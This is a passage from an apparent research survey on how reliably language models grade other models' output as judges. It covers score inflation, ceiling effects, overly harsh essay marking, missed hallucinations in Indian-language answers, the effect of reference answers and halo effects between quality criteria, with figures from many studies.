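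A judge can score too high even when it is given the right answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o grade several models' written answers to a Polish legal exam, with the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis in the prompt. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher mark than the official examining committee did and barely distinguished much better answers from much worse ones. Its marks for style and language were close to the committee's, but the two differed on substance, where GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had listed.

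Most judges were also lenient on a much simpler task in one of the first detailed studies of judges, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024). They marked short answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers to check against. The study's statistical model assumes that a judge knows the right verdict for some answers and guesses on the rest. When guessing, most judges favoured "correct", with an estimated probability of 0.69 for GPT-4, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, more often guessed "incorrect", and its estimated probability of guessing "correct" was 0.19.

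These estimates also give the two rates used above. GPT-4 could determine the correct verdict for 87% of answers, with an implied sensitivity of about 0.96 and specificity of 0.91. Llama-2 70B could do so for 66%, with an implied sensitivity of over 0.99 but a specificity of only 0.66. GPT-4 did far better here than most judges on student programs, probably because a short answer is easy to compare with a reference. It rejected 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that were too vague, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" instead of "Edward VI". The best judges in this study wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly passed, which can happen when right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones.

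### Reluctance to give low scores

Missed errors can't explain all of the inflation, because judges avoid low scores even when the prompt specifies how often to give them. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, a discussion paper from the labour-economics network IZA, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. One version of the prompt defined each score as a fifth of the group, from 1 for the worst to 5 for the best.

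By definition, each of the five categories should contain a fifth of the executives. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% in the lowest category and 3.4% in the second lowest. The average rating was 3.57, but correct use of the scale would give 3. Rating five executives in one prompt spread the scores out more, but still only 0.8% were placed in the lowest category.

Lack of knowledge could explain part of this, because the prompt contained only the names of the executive and the company, and a rater who knows little about someone may sensibly choose a score near the middle. But that should make the top scores as rare as the bottom ones, and GPT-5-mini used the top two categories far more often than the bottom two.

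Human managers rate their employees in much the same way. Rilke and Sliwka compared the results with published ratings from companies that use five-point scales. Managers rarely use the lowest two scores, and most employees receive the middle score or the one above it. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that language models learn this pattern from their training text, because performance reviews and public writing about business leaders tend to be positive. They didn't test this explanation, and the similarity alone doesn't establish it.

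In a second experiment, which had a clearer standard, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five set levels of quality and, in separate calls, rated them without being told the levels. When it rated one application at a time on a scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", it gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it rated five together and the prompt defined the scores as fifths, it put about 20% in each category. So the model can use the bottom of a scale when it has other applications for comparison and is told what share belong there. The test may have been easy, though, because the same model wrote and rated the applications.

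The leniency disappeared when the model had objective data. Rilke and Sliwka used data from an earlier experiment in which workers typed out text from 100 distorted images across ten pages. GPT-5-mini saw a worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread of all workers' results. When the prompt defined each score as a fifth of the workers, the model's ratings were no longer too high or bunched in the middle, even though it rated each worker separately. On the scale with verbal labels, it still gave 56.5% of workers the middle score. The data showed how a worker ranked, but the prompt didn't define how good a result had to be to exceed expectations.

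In this experiment, human supervisors also rated the same workers from 0 to 100. They gave about ten points more when they knew the rating would determine the worker's bonus, but the bonus had no effect on GPT-5-mini's ratings. People can be generous out of concern for the person they are rating, whereas the model's leniency seems to come from the lack of a clear standard.

If a judge has no clear standard, parts of the prompt other than the answer can change its scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score 2,780 answers from 1 to 5, then changed the prompt without changing the answers. Listing the rubric from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 23.6% of the scores, and adding a reference answer labelled as a 5 changed 45.5%. Some of the changes caused by the reference answer may be improvements, because it also contains useful information,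 but the order of the rubric contains none.

### When most answers get the top mark

Inflation does the most damage when scores reach the top of the scale. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and always gives one point too many. Answers that deserve 2, 3 and 4 receive 3, 4 and 5, so the differences between them stay the same, and subtracting a point would correct the scores. But an answer that deserves a 5 also receives a 5, because the scale stops there, and no later correction can separate it from the answer that deserves a 4. In PARIKSHA, the judge gave full marks to 31 sets of answers, so its scores can't separate those either.

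*Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes this ceiling effect in practice. The researchers wanted to know which new, cheaper models summarized well enough for a commercial product, but their judge's scores were too close together to show which model was best. The scores were also close on three public benchmarks with a scale from 1 to 10. The widest gap between five models was 0.412 points, and every model scored at least 9.972 on hallucination (where 10 is best) on every benchmark.

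When a judge scores most answers near the maximum, its scores also correlate less with human scores because they hardly vary. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two judges graded student work in three subjects. Their correlation with human marks was about 0.48 in programming but close to zero in mathematics (0.00 and −0.04), where both judges gave most answers nearly full marks.

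High scores may simply mean that the answers are good. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), judges gave tightly bunched high scores to reference translations and summaries, which are meant to be very good. When they scored the output of real systems, every judge's average fell and its scores varied more, so the bunching in that study came largely from the texts.

In other cases the judge clearly causes the high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) used pairs of answers where GPT-4 had preferred one to the other. Without a reference answer, some judges gave even the rejected answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in only 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%, and many pairs tied.

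Judges also differ when they score identical answers. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested judges on research-level mathematics, using a scale from 1 to 10. Two open models from OpenAI used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models gave the same solutions scores close to 10. The ceiling effect was stronger in the larger Qwen3 model, so using a larger judge doesn't always reduce score inflation.

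Capable judges can still separate good answers from bad ones well on tasks that suit them. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) measured how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. On difficult science and mathematics questions, the more capable judges achieved between 0.907 and 0.934, compared with 0.5 for chance. Larger models' scores also generally changed less when the numerical scale changed.

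### Recent judges, including some that are too harsh

Some recent models inflate scores less, and a few hardly inflate them at all. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compared five judges with human experts on up to 302 answers. The experts gave an average score of 36.17%, which left the judges plenty of room to score higher.

| Judge | Average difference from experts, in percentage points |
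|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 |

These averages make the judges look more accurate than they were on single answers. Grok 4.3's scores were only two points too high on average, but its score for a given answer was typically 13 points away from the experts' score, the largest error of the five judges. GPT-5.4 had the smallest error, about ten points.

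Other studies found moderate inflation. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge rated work that people produced with GPT models at 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the judge gave 3.56 and the human raters gave 3.40. Small models can inflate scores much more. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B scored answers an average of 23.0 points higher than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher.

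Comparing judges only with each other can make an accurate one look too strict. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) had five judges score assessments of how risky a merchant is for a payment company. GPT-5.1's scores were 0.33 points below the other judges' scores. But the five judges' scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 payment-industry experts, and GPT-5.1's were within 0.01 points of the experts' scores.

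Judges are often too harsh on student essays. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower marks than people did. The differences ranged from 30 points too high for Llama 3.3 70B to 189 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked them, so they may not be a reliable standard. But Sunkavalli also tested 11 of the judges on 1,400 English essays, each marked by two trained people. All 11 were again too harsh, by averages ranging from 12% to 31% of the scale, while the two people differed by about 1%.

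*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same tendency on essays by people learning English. A Gemini judge scored them 0.35 to 0.76 levels below the average of two human ratings, depending on the quality it was rating. One possible reason is that mistakes are often easier to see in student essays than in a chatbot's fluent text. Human markers may also make allowances for students that a judge doesn't. None of these studies scored student essays and chatbot answers with the same rubric, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

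Harshness can also depend on the subject. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges overrated proofs in combinatorics by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some judges underrated proofs in complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 by 0.14 and Grok 4 by 0.15. They suggest that judges penalize proofs for leaving out routine steps, while experts accept the omission.

The misclassification formula gives a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. The models wrote mostly valid proofs in complex analysis and many flawed ones in combinatorics, so a judge with the same error rates in both subjects would score complex analysis too low and combinatorics too high. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 12.3% of valid proofs overall. That alone would make its pass rate about 12 points too low in a subject where nearly all the proofs are valid. The gap in complex analysis is close to this, although it is a gap in average scores,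 not pass rates.

Sunkavalli at first found a similar pattern in the Portuguese essays. On average, judges marked the weakest fifth 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. But some essays are in the weakest fifth only because a person marked them too low, and any second marker would tend to score those higher. To rule this out, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' marks with the other person's. Judges were still more generous to weak essays than to strong ones on two of the four essay sets. They showed no such pattern on the third set and the opposite pattern on the fourth.

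A judge's correlation with human marks does not show whether its own marks are too high or too low. On the Portuguese essays, all 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were close, at 0.50 and 0.53, but their average marks for the same essays were 219 points apart. Marks can also change when a developer updates a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 had, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite.

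## Why judges miss invented facts

PARIKSHA's human raters passed 42% of the Kannada answers as free of hallucination, while the GPT-4 judge passed 71%. The most extreme case was Llamavaad, a Hindi model. The judge passed all 20 of its answers, although human raters found false or invented content in every one.

The table extends the comparison to all ten languages. The percentages are this report's own calculations from the results for each model in the appendix to Watts and colleagues. The last column gives the minimum share of the answers people failed that the judge passed. In Kannada, for example, people passed 117 of the 280 answers and failed 163, while the judge passed 199. Even if those 199 included all 117 that people passed, the other 82 were answers that people failed, which is 50% of the 163.

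| Language | People passed | Judge passed | Of the answers people failed, the judge passed at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 49% | 87% | 74% |
| Bengali | 38% | 74% | 58% |
| Malayalam | 33% | 71% | 57% |
| Gujarati | 32% | 69% | 54% |
| Odia | 24% | 64% | 52% |
| Marathi | 33% | 68% | 52% |
| Tamil | 49% | 75% | 51% |
| Kannada | 42% | 71% | 50% |
| Punjabi | 35% | 63% | 44% |
| Telugu | 58% | 69% | 26% |
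| All | 40% | 72% | 53% |

The judge passed at least as many answers as people did in all 144 combinations of model and language. It passed all 20 answers in 45 combinations, while people did so in three.

The low correlation between raters' hallucination scores suggests that the human labels contain mistakes too. But purely random mistakes would move the human pass rate towards 50%, so they couldn't have lowered it from something like the judge's 72% to 40%.

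### How much the set-up explains

The judge's rubric was a poor test. An answer scored 1 if it was grounded in "the information provided in the input" and 0 if it introduced claims that the input neither contained nor implied. The input was only a question, so almost every useful answer would score 0 if the rubric were taken literally, because an answer has to add information that the question lacks. For example, one finance question asked about the difference between a debit card and a credit card, and any explanation of either card would score 0.

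The judge evidently didn't apply the rubric that way, since it passed 72% of the answers. It may have looked only for conflicts with the question, and almost any answer on the right subject would pass that test. The rubric had no instruction to check whether an answer's claims were true. Watts and colleagues adapted their prompts from earlier work, including the 2023 study by Hada and colleagues. Some of the texts in that study were summaries, which can be checked against the text they summarize.

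Unlike the judge, human raters failed an answer for a single false statement and looked facts up online. The judge had no search tool, so on a question about a local custom it could use only what it had learned in training.

These rules make the Llamavaad result look less extreme. People gave its answers an average of 1 out of 2 for task quality, and their guidelines allowed a 1 for a partly correct answer with a little hallucination. Many of the 20 answers therefore probably contained some correct information and at least one mistake. The judge still missed or didn't count the mistakes every time.

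PARIKSHA's results alone can't separate the effects of the judge's ability from those of the conditions it worked under, but other experiments have changed those conditions one at a time.

### No evidence to check against

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran judges on seven public datasets and varied only what the judge saw. In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system, which answers questions from passages it retrieves, replied that it couldn't determine the cost from the passages, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $500.

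A judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it was given only the answer. The answer was fluent and suitably cautious, and nothing in its text could have revealed the mistake. The judge identified the error when it was also given the passages.

The same effect appears on LLM-AggreFact, a dataset that labels single sentences and claims by whether a source supports them. Three judges had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, where guessing scores 0.5. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

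Kumar and colleagues also tested which information helps a judge. Providing the source accounted for all of the improvement in finding errors, and stating the requirements for the answer reduced false alarms the most. Adding the user's question improved neither, and it was the only one of the three that the judge had in PARIKSHA.

On a question-answering dataset, a system's answers got worse when it revised them in response to feedback from a judge that saw the question but not the source.

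Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their targets, and most of their theory's numerical predictions failed. The measured effect of the source is large enough to be credible without the theory, but the exact sizes of the smaller effects may differ in other data.

### Missing knowledge

On general-knowledge questions, a judge without a source can still use what it learned in training. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a judge's grading depends on that knowledge. Six models answered 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and analysts with finance degrees marked the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the same answers. The paper split each judge's results by whether it had answered the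 question correctly itself.

The table gives agreement with people for four of the judges.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Three of the four judges agreed with people much less on questions they had themselves answered wrong. The fourth, Yi, did poorly on both kinds. With a correct, human-written answer in the prompt, the judges graded the same questions fairly well (last column), so they had lacked the answer, and it is unlikely that these questions are simply harder for anyone to grade. A reference that GPT-4o had written itself raised its agreement only from 0.21 to 0.24. The estimates are rough, with a margin of 0.12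 on GPT-4o's 0.21, but the human-written reference made a much larger difference than that.

An overall average can hide this weakness. GPT-4o answered most of the questions correctly, so its agreement on the full set was 0.48 without a reference. But a developer testing a stronger model most needs GPT-4o to grade the questions it couldn't answer.

Missing knowledge is probably a bigger problem in Indian languages. *BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 10,265 questions in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. The models weren't acting as judges, but a model that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to check it well.

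Some of the questions had a false premise, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers), and the correct response was to call them invalid. The models averaged 0.57 on these questions in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages, even though the questions were translations of each other. They also did slightly worse on facts about India than on general facts. This is consistent with PARIKSHA, where the judge agreed with people especially little on cultural questions.

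Part of the gap between languages may come from the test. Terdalkar and colleagues translated the questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and bilingual reviewers checked only about 10% of them. Most categories required an exact match, which penalises a different spelling of a correct name. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 0.44 overall, but 0.61 when near matches counted and answers in the wrong language could earn credit. The models tested are also far weaker than the best current ones, so the results are better evidence of a gap between languages than of how much today's judges know.

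### False statements in well-written answers

Judges also miss errors about facts they probably know. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write answers in English and then add a specific kind of error to each. For example, it changed 1987 to 1887 or "electricity" to "magnetism". People checked every altered answer. GPT-4-Turbo then scored the original and altered versions in separate calls.

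GPT-4-Turbo left the score unchanged despite a factual error in 54% to 76% of cases, depending on the prompt. Lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these misses, because the model had written the correct versions itself. It missed fewer errors in reasoning and calculation, leaving the score unchanged in 22% to 43% of cases, perhaps because it could find these errors by working through the steps.

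More detailed instructions didn't help. A prompt that told the judge to look specifically for hallucinations and gave it a rubric had the worst result, 76%, while a simple request for an explanation and a score had the best, 54%. Widening the rubrics' scale from three points to five brought only a slight improvement, even though one small error may not seem to deserve the loss of a whole point on a three-point scale.

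Sometimes the judge described the error in its explanation and still didn't lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues used another model to search the explanations for such cases and found that they made up only a small part of the errors that didn't lower the score. In most cases, the explanation didn't mention the error.

Confident wording may be one reason. After reading some of the PARIKSHA judge's verdicts, Watts and colleagues concluded that hallucinations presented confidently tended to mislead it. The published scores support part of this explanation. In 62 of the 144 combinations of model and language, people gave the answers an average of at least 1.5 out of 2 for linguistic acceptability. Of the answers in these sets that people failed for hallucination, the judge passed at least 73%. In the 33 sets with an average below 0.5, it passed between 23% and 26%. (These figures are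 again this report's own arithmetic.)

The judge rejected most false answers when the language was also bad, and passed most of them when the language was good. This may be why it missed the most in Hindi, where people scored the language highest. In Telugu, where the minimum was lowest, 79 of the 127 answers that people failed came from four weak models, and people gave three of those models 0 for language on every answer.

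Fluency and confidence are different qualities, and the mistakes in fluent answers may also be harder to find. To isolate the effect of confidence, an experiment would have to compare two versions of an answer that state the same false fact, one confidently and the other hesitantly. Neither Watts and colleagues nor Doddapaneni and colleagues did this, so the effect of confidence is less well established than the effects of missing evidence and missing knowledge.

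### What a reference answer fixes

A correct reference answer gives the judge something to check a response against and may supply facts the judge doesn't know. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages, with and without a reference answer. Without one, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally agreed with a sample of human verdicts.

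A judge can become too strict when it has a reference answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests models on questions about statutes. Its judge, given the official answer to each question, agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly passed 0.9% of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8%. It therefore passed 85% of the answers people accepted (sensitivity) and failed 97% of those they rejected (specificity). Some of the answers it wrongly failed were consistent with the official one but less specific.

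Doddapaneni and colleagues found a similar pattern. When GPT-4-Turbo had the original answer as a reference, it gave a perfect score to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. But it also withheld a perfect score from 37% of the answers with harmless changes, such as a paraphrase that kept all the facts. Llama-3 70B withheld one from 87% of these answers. A judge that rarely gives a perfect score will seem to catch nearly every error, so the 11% is partly due to GPT-4-Turbo's strictness. The 11% can't be compared directly with the 54% to 76% above, which measure how often scores stayed the same.

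The reference has to be right, but references written by language models often aren't. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found 15 that were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. The quality of the reference can matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when given good references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

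A reference can also fail if it contradicts what the judge learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the name in a correct reference with a wrong one and changing the answers to match. The judges' scores became much less reliable. The same conflict would arise if the reference were right and the judge's own knowledge were wrong or out of date.

References work best when a question has one right answer. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference summary to help them check summaries of news articles. Without the article, the reference did not help. Balanced accuracy was 0.552 with the reference and 0.565 with only the summary being checked. Giving the judge the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that identify a real error), but adding the reference removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have treated acceptable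 differences between two good summaries as mistakes.

Judges can miss reasoning errors even when they have a reference and a detailed rubric. *RealMath-Eval* gave four judges both, along with 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams.

| Judge | Exactly the expert's mark | At least two points out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
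| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the solutions, gave the same score as the first marker on 82% of them, and never differed by as much as two points. The rubric was therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Gemini 3 Pro's scores were off by at least two points on 64 solutions. In 26 of these, the most common problem, it misjudged how severely to treat a mistake, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or an unusual layout.

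All four judges did better on language models' solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points on 12.8% of those, less than half its rate on student work. Tests that rely on model-written errors, including those planted by Doddapaneni and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well judges catch human mistakes.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A developer can have a model split an answer into separate claims and check each one against the relevant part of a source, instead of giving one verdict on the whole answer. Suppose an answer says that a vaccine requires two doses, that they should be four weeks apart, and that the vaccine is free at public hospitals. If the source confirms the doses and the interval but lists a fee, the model rejects only the last claim. A person can then look up that claim without rereading the rest.

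The LLM-AggreFact results above show how well judges do this kind of check, since the dataset labels single claims and sentences. A balanced accuracy of just under 0.8 is a large improvement on guessing, but the errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a checker correctly accepts 78% of true claims and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it accepts all ten claims in a completely true answer is

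0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

This checker would wrongly fail 92% of such answers under the rule PARIKSHA's raters followed, where one false statement fails an answer. The figure may be lower in practice, because the checker's mistakes may cluster in a few difficult answers. Even so, the checker is more useful for choosing claims for a person to verify than for failing answers automatically.

Kumar and colleagues found that a checker given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full text. Placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by two to five percentage points.

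Giving the judge a plausible but wrong source document of the same length as the correct one raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. In a separate test, asking the judge to cite a numbered sentence from the source for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

The checker does not have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues also used a small entailment model, which only decides whether a statement follows from a text. On answers drawn closely from a source, it found 92.7% of the errors, while a language-model judge with the same source found 91.5% and raised more false alarms; the small model raised a quarter fewer. But on summaries, which often reword the original, the small model's balanced accuracy was 0.522, barely better than chance.

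Checking claims one at a time can't catch some errors because they aren't in any single claim. If a health answer leaves out an essential warning, the checker has no statement to reject. It may also miss a bad argument, since every sentence in a proof can be true even when the conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

The method also needs a reliable source, which may be hard to find for questions like PARIKSHA's on local culture. If nobody has written about a village custom, a checker can report only that it found no support for a claim, and the claim may still be true.

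## Why separate qualities get similar scores

Developers ask a judge for several scores to learn what is wrong with an answer. For example, a high score for linguistic acceptability and a low one for task quality would indicate that a model writes well but doesn't answer the question. In PARIKSHA, the GPT-4 judge's scores seldom differed in this way. Watts and colleagues observed that people were better at telling the two qualities apart.

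One likely cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences ratings that should be separate. Psychologists have studied it in human raters since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920.

A model that writes well often answers well too, so similar scores don't prove a halo effect. The simplest test is to compare the judge's scores with human scores for the same answers. The judge separates two qualities less than people do if its scores for them are closer together or more highly correlated than the human scores.

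### Language and task quality in PARIKSHA

The table shows five cases where people gave a model clearly different scores for language (linguistic acceptability) and task quality. Each figure is the average score of 20 answers, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | People: language | People: task quality | Judge: language | Judge: task quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misal (Marathi) | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
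| Navarasa (Hindi) | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Airavata (Hindi) | 1.85 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| AryaBhatta-Llama3GenZ (Punjabi) | 1.95 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4 (Odia) | 0.30 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.90 |

People thought Misal wrote good Marathi but answered the questions badly. The judge scored its language 0.60 points lower than people did and its task quality 0.30 points higher, which reduced the gap between the two scores from 1.40 points to 0.50. For Navarasa and Airavata, the gap disappeared.

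In 17 of the 144 combinations of model and language, the judge scored language lower than humans did, and in 15 of those 17 it scored task quality higher than they did. Score inflation alone would have raised both scores. A halo effect would produce this pattern, with good language raising the score for content and poor content lowering the score for language. (The counts, gaps and correlations for PARIKSHA in this section are this report's own calculations.)

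Errors in opposite directions can also make a total look accurate. With hallucination included, Misal's total was 2.35 out of 5 from people and 2.55 from the judge. A developer who checked only the totals would conclude that the judge had scored Misal accurately.

Across all 144 combinations, the average gap between the two scores was 0.35 points for people and 0.11 for the judge. The gap was more than half a point in 38 combinations for people and in none for the judge. The correlation between the two qualities was 0.85 in the human averages and 0.97 in the judge's.

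The ceiling effect partly explains why the judge's scores for the two qualities were so similar, since the 31 combinations with full marks for everything leave no room for a gap. In the 30 combinations where the judge's two scores averaged between 0.5 and 1.5, and so had room to differ, its average gap was 0.20 points, compared with 0.36 for people. The judge still separated the two qualities less than people did, but the difference was smaller than the overall figures suggest.

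The gibberish checkbox made the human scores more alike, and the judge's separate calls should have made its scores less alike. Without these two differences, the contrast between people and the judge might have been larger.

The task-quality instructions differ in the other direction, since only people had to mark false answers down. That would widen the gap between people's language and task-quality scores for a model that writes fluently but gets facts wrong. It doesn't explain why the judge gave Misal, Navarasa and Airavata lower language scores than people did.

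The published tables contain only averages, so they can't show whether the judge's two scores for the same answer rose and fell together. An experiment that changes one quality of a text at a time gives more direct evidence.

### Adding one defect at a time

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, started with 1,000 good English summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data. They made 18 altered versions of each, each with one kind of defect. Judges then scored the original and altered texts on 11 qualities, one at a time. A spelling mistake, for example, should lower the score for grammar but not the score for coherence.

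Forty people judged a sample, with four people on each item, to check which scores each defect should affect. Their answers matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases when they had detailed definitions of the qualities.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell for five of the defects, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Defect | Score that should fall | Fall in that score | Fall in an unrelated score |
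|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.65 | 1.16 (coherence) |
| Statements that contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 (grammar) |
| Invented details | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.41 (grammar) |
| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 (grammar) |
| A missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 (grammar) |

The contradictions had the widest effect. In one source conversation, Brian tells Josh that other brands of tablet are better than Apple. The altered summary, still in good English, has Brian call Apple the best. Such contradictions lowered the grammar score almost as much as the spelling mistakes did, and lowered the simplicity score by 2.54 points.

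Invented details affected the grammar score much less, so the judge didn't mark down every quality for every fault. Some defects also hardly changed the scores at all. For example, reordering the sentences barely affected the coherence score, even though people agreed that it should. Two scores can therefore also be similar because the judge missed the one defect that should separate them.

GPT-4 was better at lowering the right score but worse at leaving the others unchanged, especially when a text had bad grammar or contradicted its source. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern on SummEval, a dataset of summaries with expert ratings. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more than GPT-3.5 did (an average correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.52), but it seemed to confuse the qualities more.

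GPT-3.5 gave much the same scores whether the prompt contained a full definition of a quality or only its name, so vague definitions were not the main reason separate qualities got similar scores. Bad grammar and contradictions still lowered the scores when the prompt named no quality. Hu and colleagues concluded that the judge has a default way of assessing text that persists whatever quality the prompt specifies.

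Explicitly telling the judge to consider only the quality in question brought slight, unstable improvements. Asking it to list the relevant problems before scoring, or to check afterwards that it had followed the definition, did not work consistently either.

The experiment has some weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the altered texts for 14 of the 18 defects, and the researchers inspected only a sample, so some texts may have had unintended faults. The texts were also short and in English, and the judge models are now old.

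### Explanations that belong to another quality

A judge's written explanations can show whether it scored the intended quality. *METAL* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) examined scores and explanations in ten languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 summaries of news articles, and about half the prompts asked for a bad summary so that quality would vary. Three native speakers rated each summary on the same five qualities as in the group's 2023 study. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 then scored the summaries, with a separate call for each quality.

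The table gives average agreement with human scores over the ten languages, using the more detailed of two prompts. The measure is a weighted F1 score, which combines how often a judge's scores are right with how many of the human scores it reproduces. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The averages were calculated for this report.

| Quality | Between people | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
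|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Content quality | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Task quality | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Hallucination | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Problematic content | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 did best on hallucination and problematic content, where agreement was easier to reach because there were only two possible scores and most summaries had neither problem. They could also check for hallucination against the original article, which the judge in PARIKSHA did not have.

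GPT-4's agreement score on linguistic acceptability was 0.85 in Chinese and 0.82 in English, but only 0.47 in Japanese and 0.22 in Bengali. People agreed well with each other in all four languages, with scores from 0.81 to 0.95.

Good agreement on a score didn't mean the judge had a good reason for it. When the judges and people gave different scores, Hada and colleagues found explanations from the judges that had little to do with the quality being scored. GPT-4 gave a French summary 0 for content quality because it misrepresented the article, although content quality was meant to cover problems such as repetition and unnatural language. PaLM 2 took a point off a Chinese summary for adding nothing new to the article, although a summary shouldn't add new information.

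Some explanations contradicted the score. PaLM 2 gave an Arabic summary full marks for linguistic acceptability while describing it as wordy and lacking natural rhythm. A judge's explanation is therefore not a reliable record of how it chose the score.

Human raters made similar mistakes. Two of the three raters gave an Arabic summary only 1 for linguistic acceptability, but their comments were about its length and missing content. All three raters gave full marks for task quality to a Hindi summary in which a president praised an incident that the president had actually condemned. One explained that the lack of grammatical errors "makes the task accuracy good". The researchers chose these examples by hand, so they don't show how often people or judges make such mistakes.

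### One call or several

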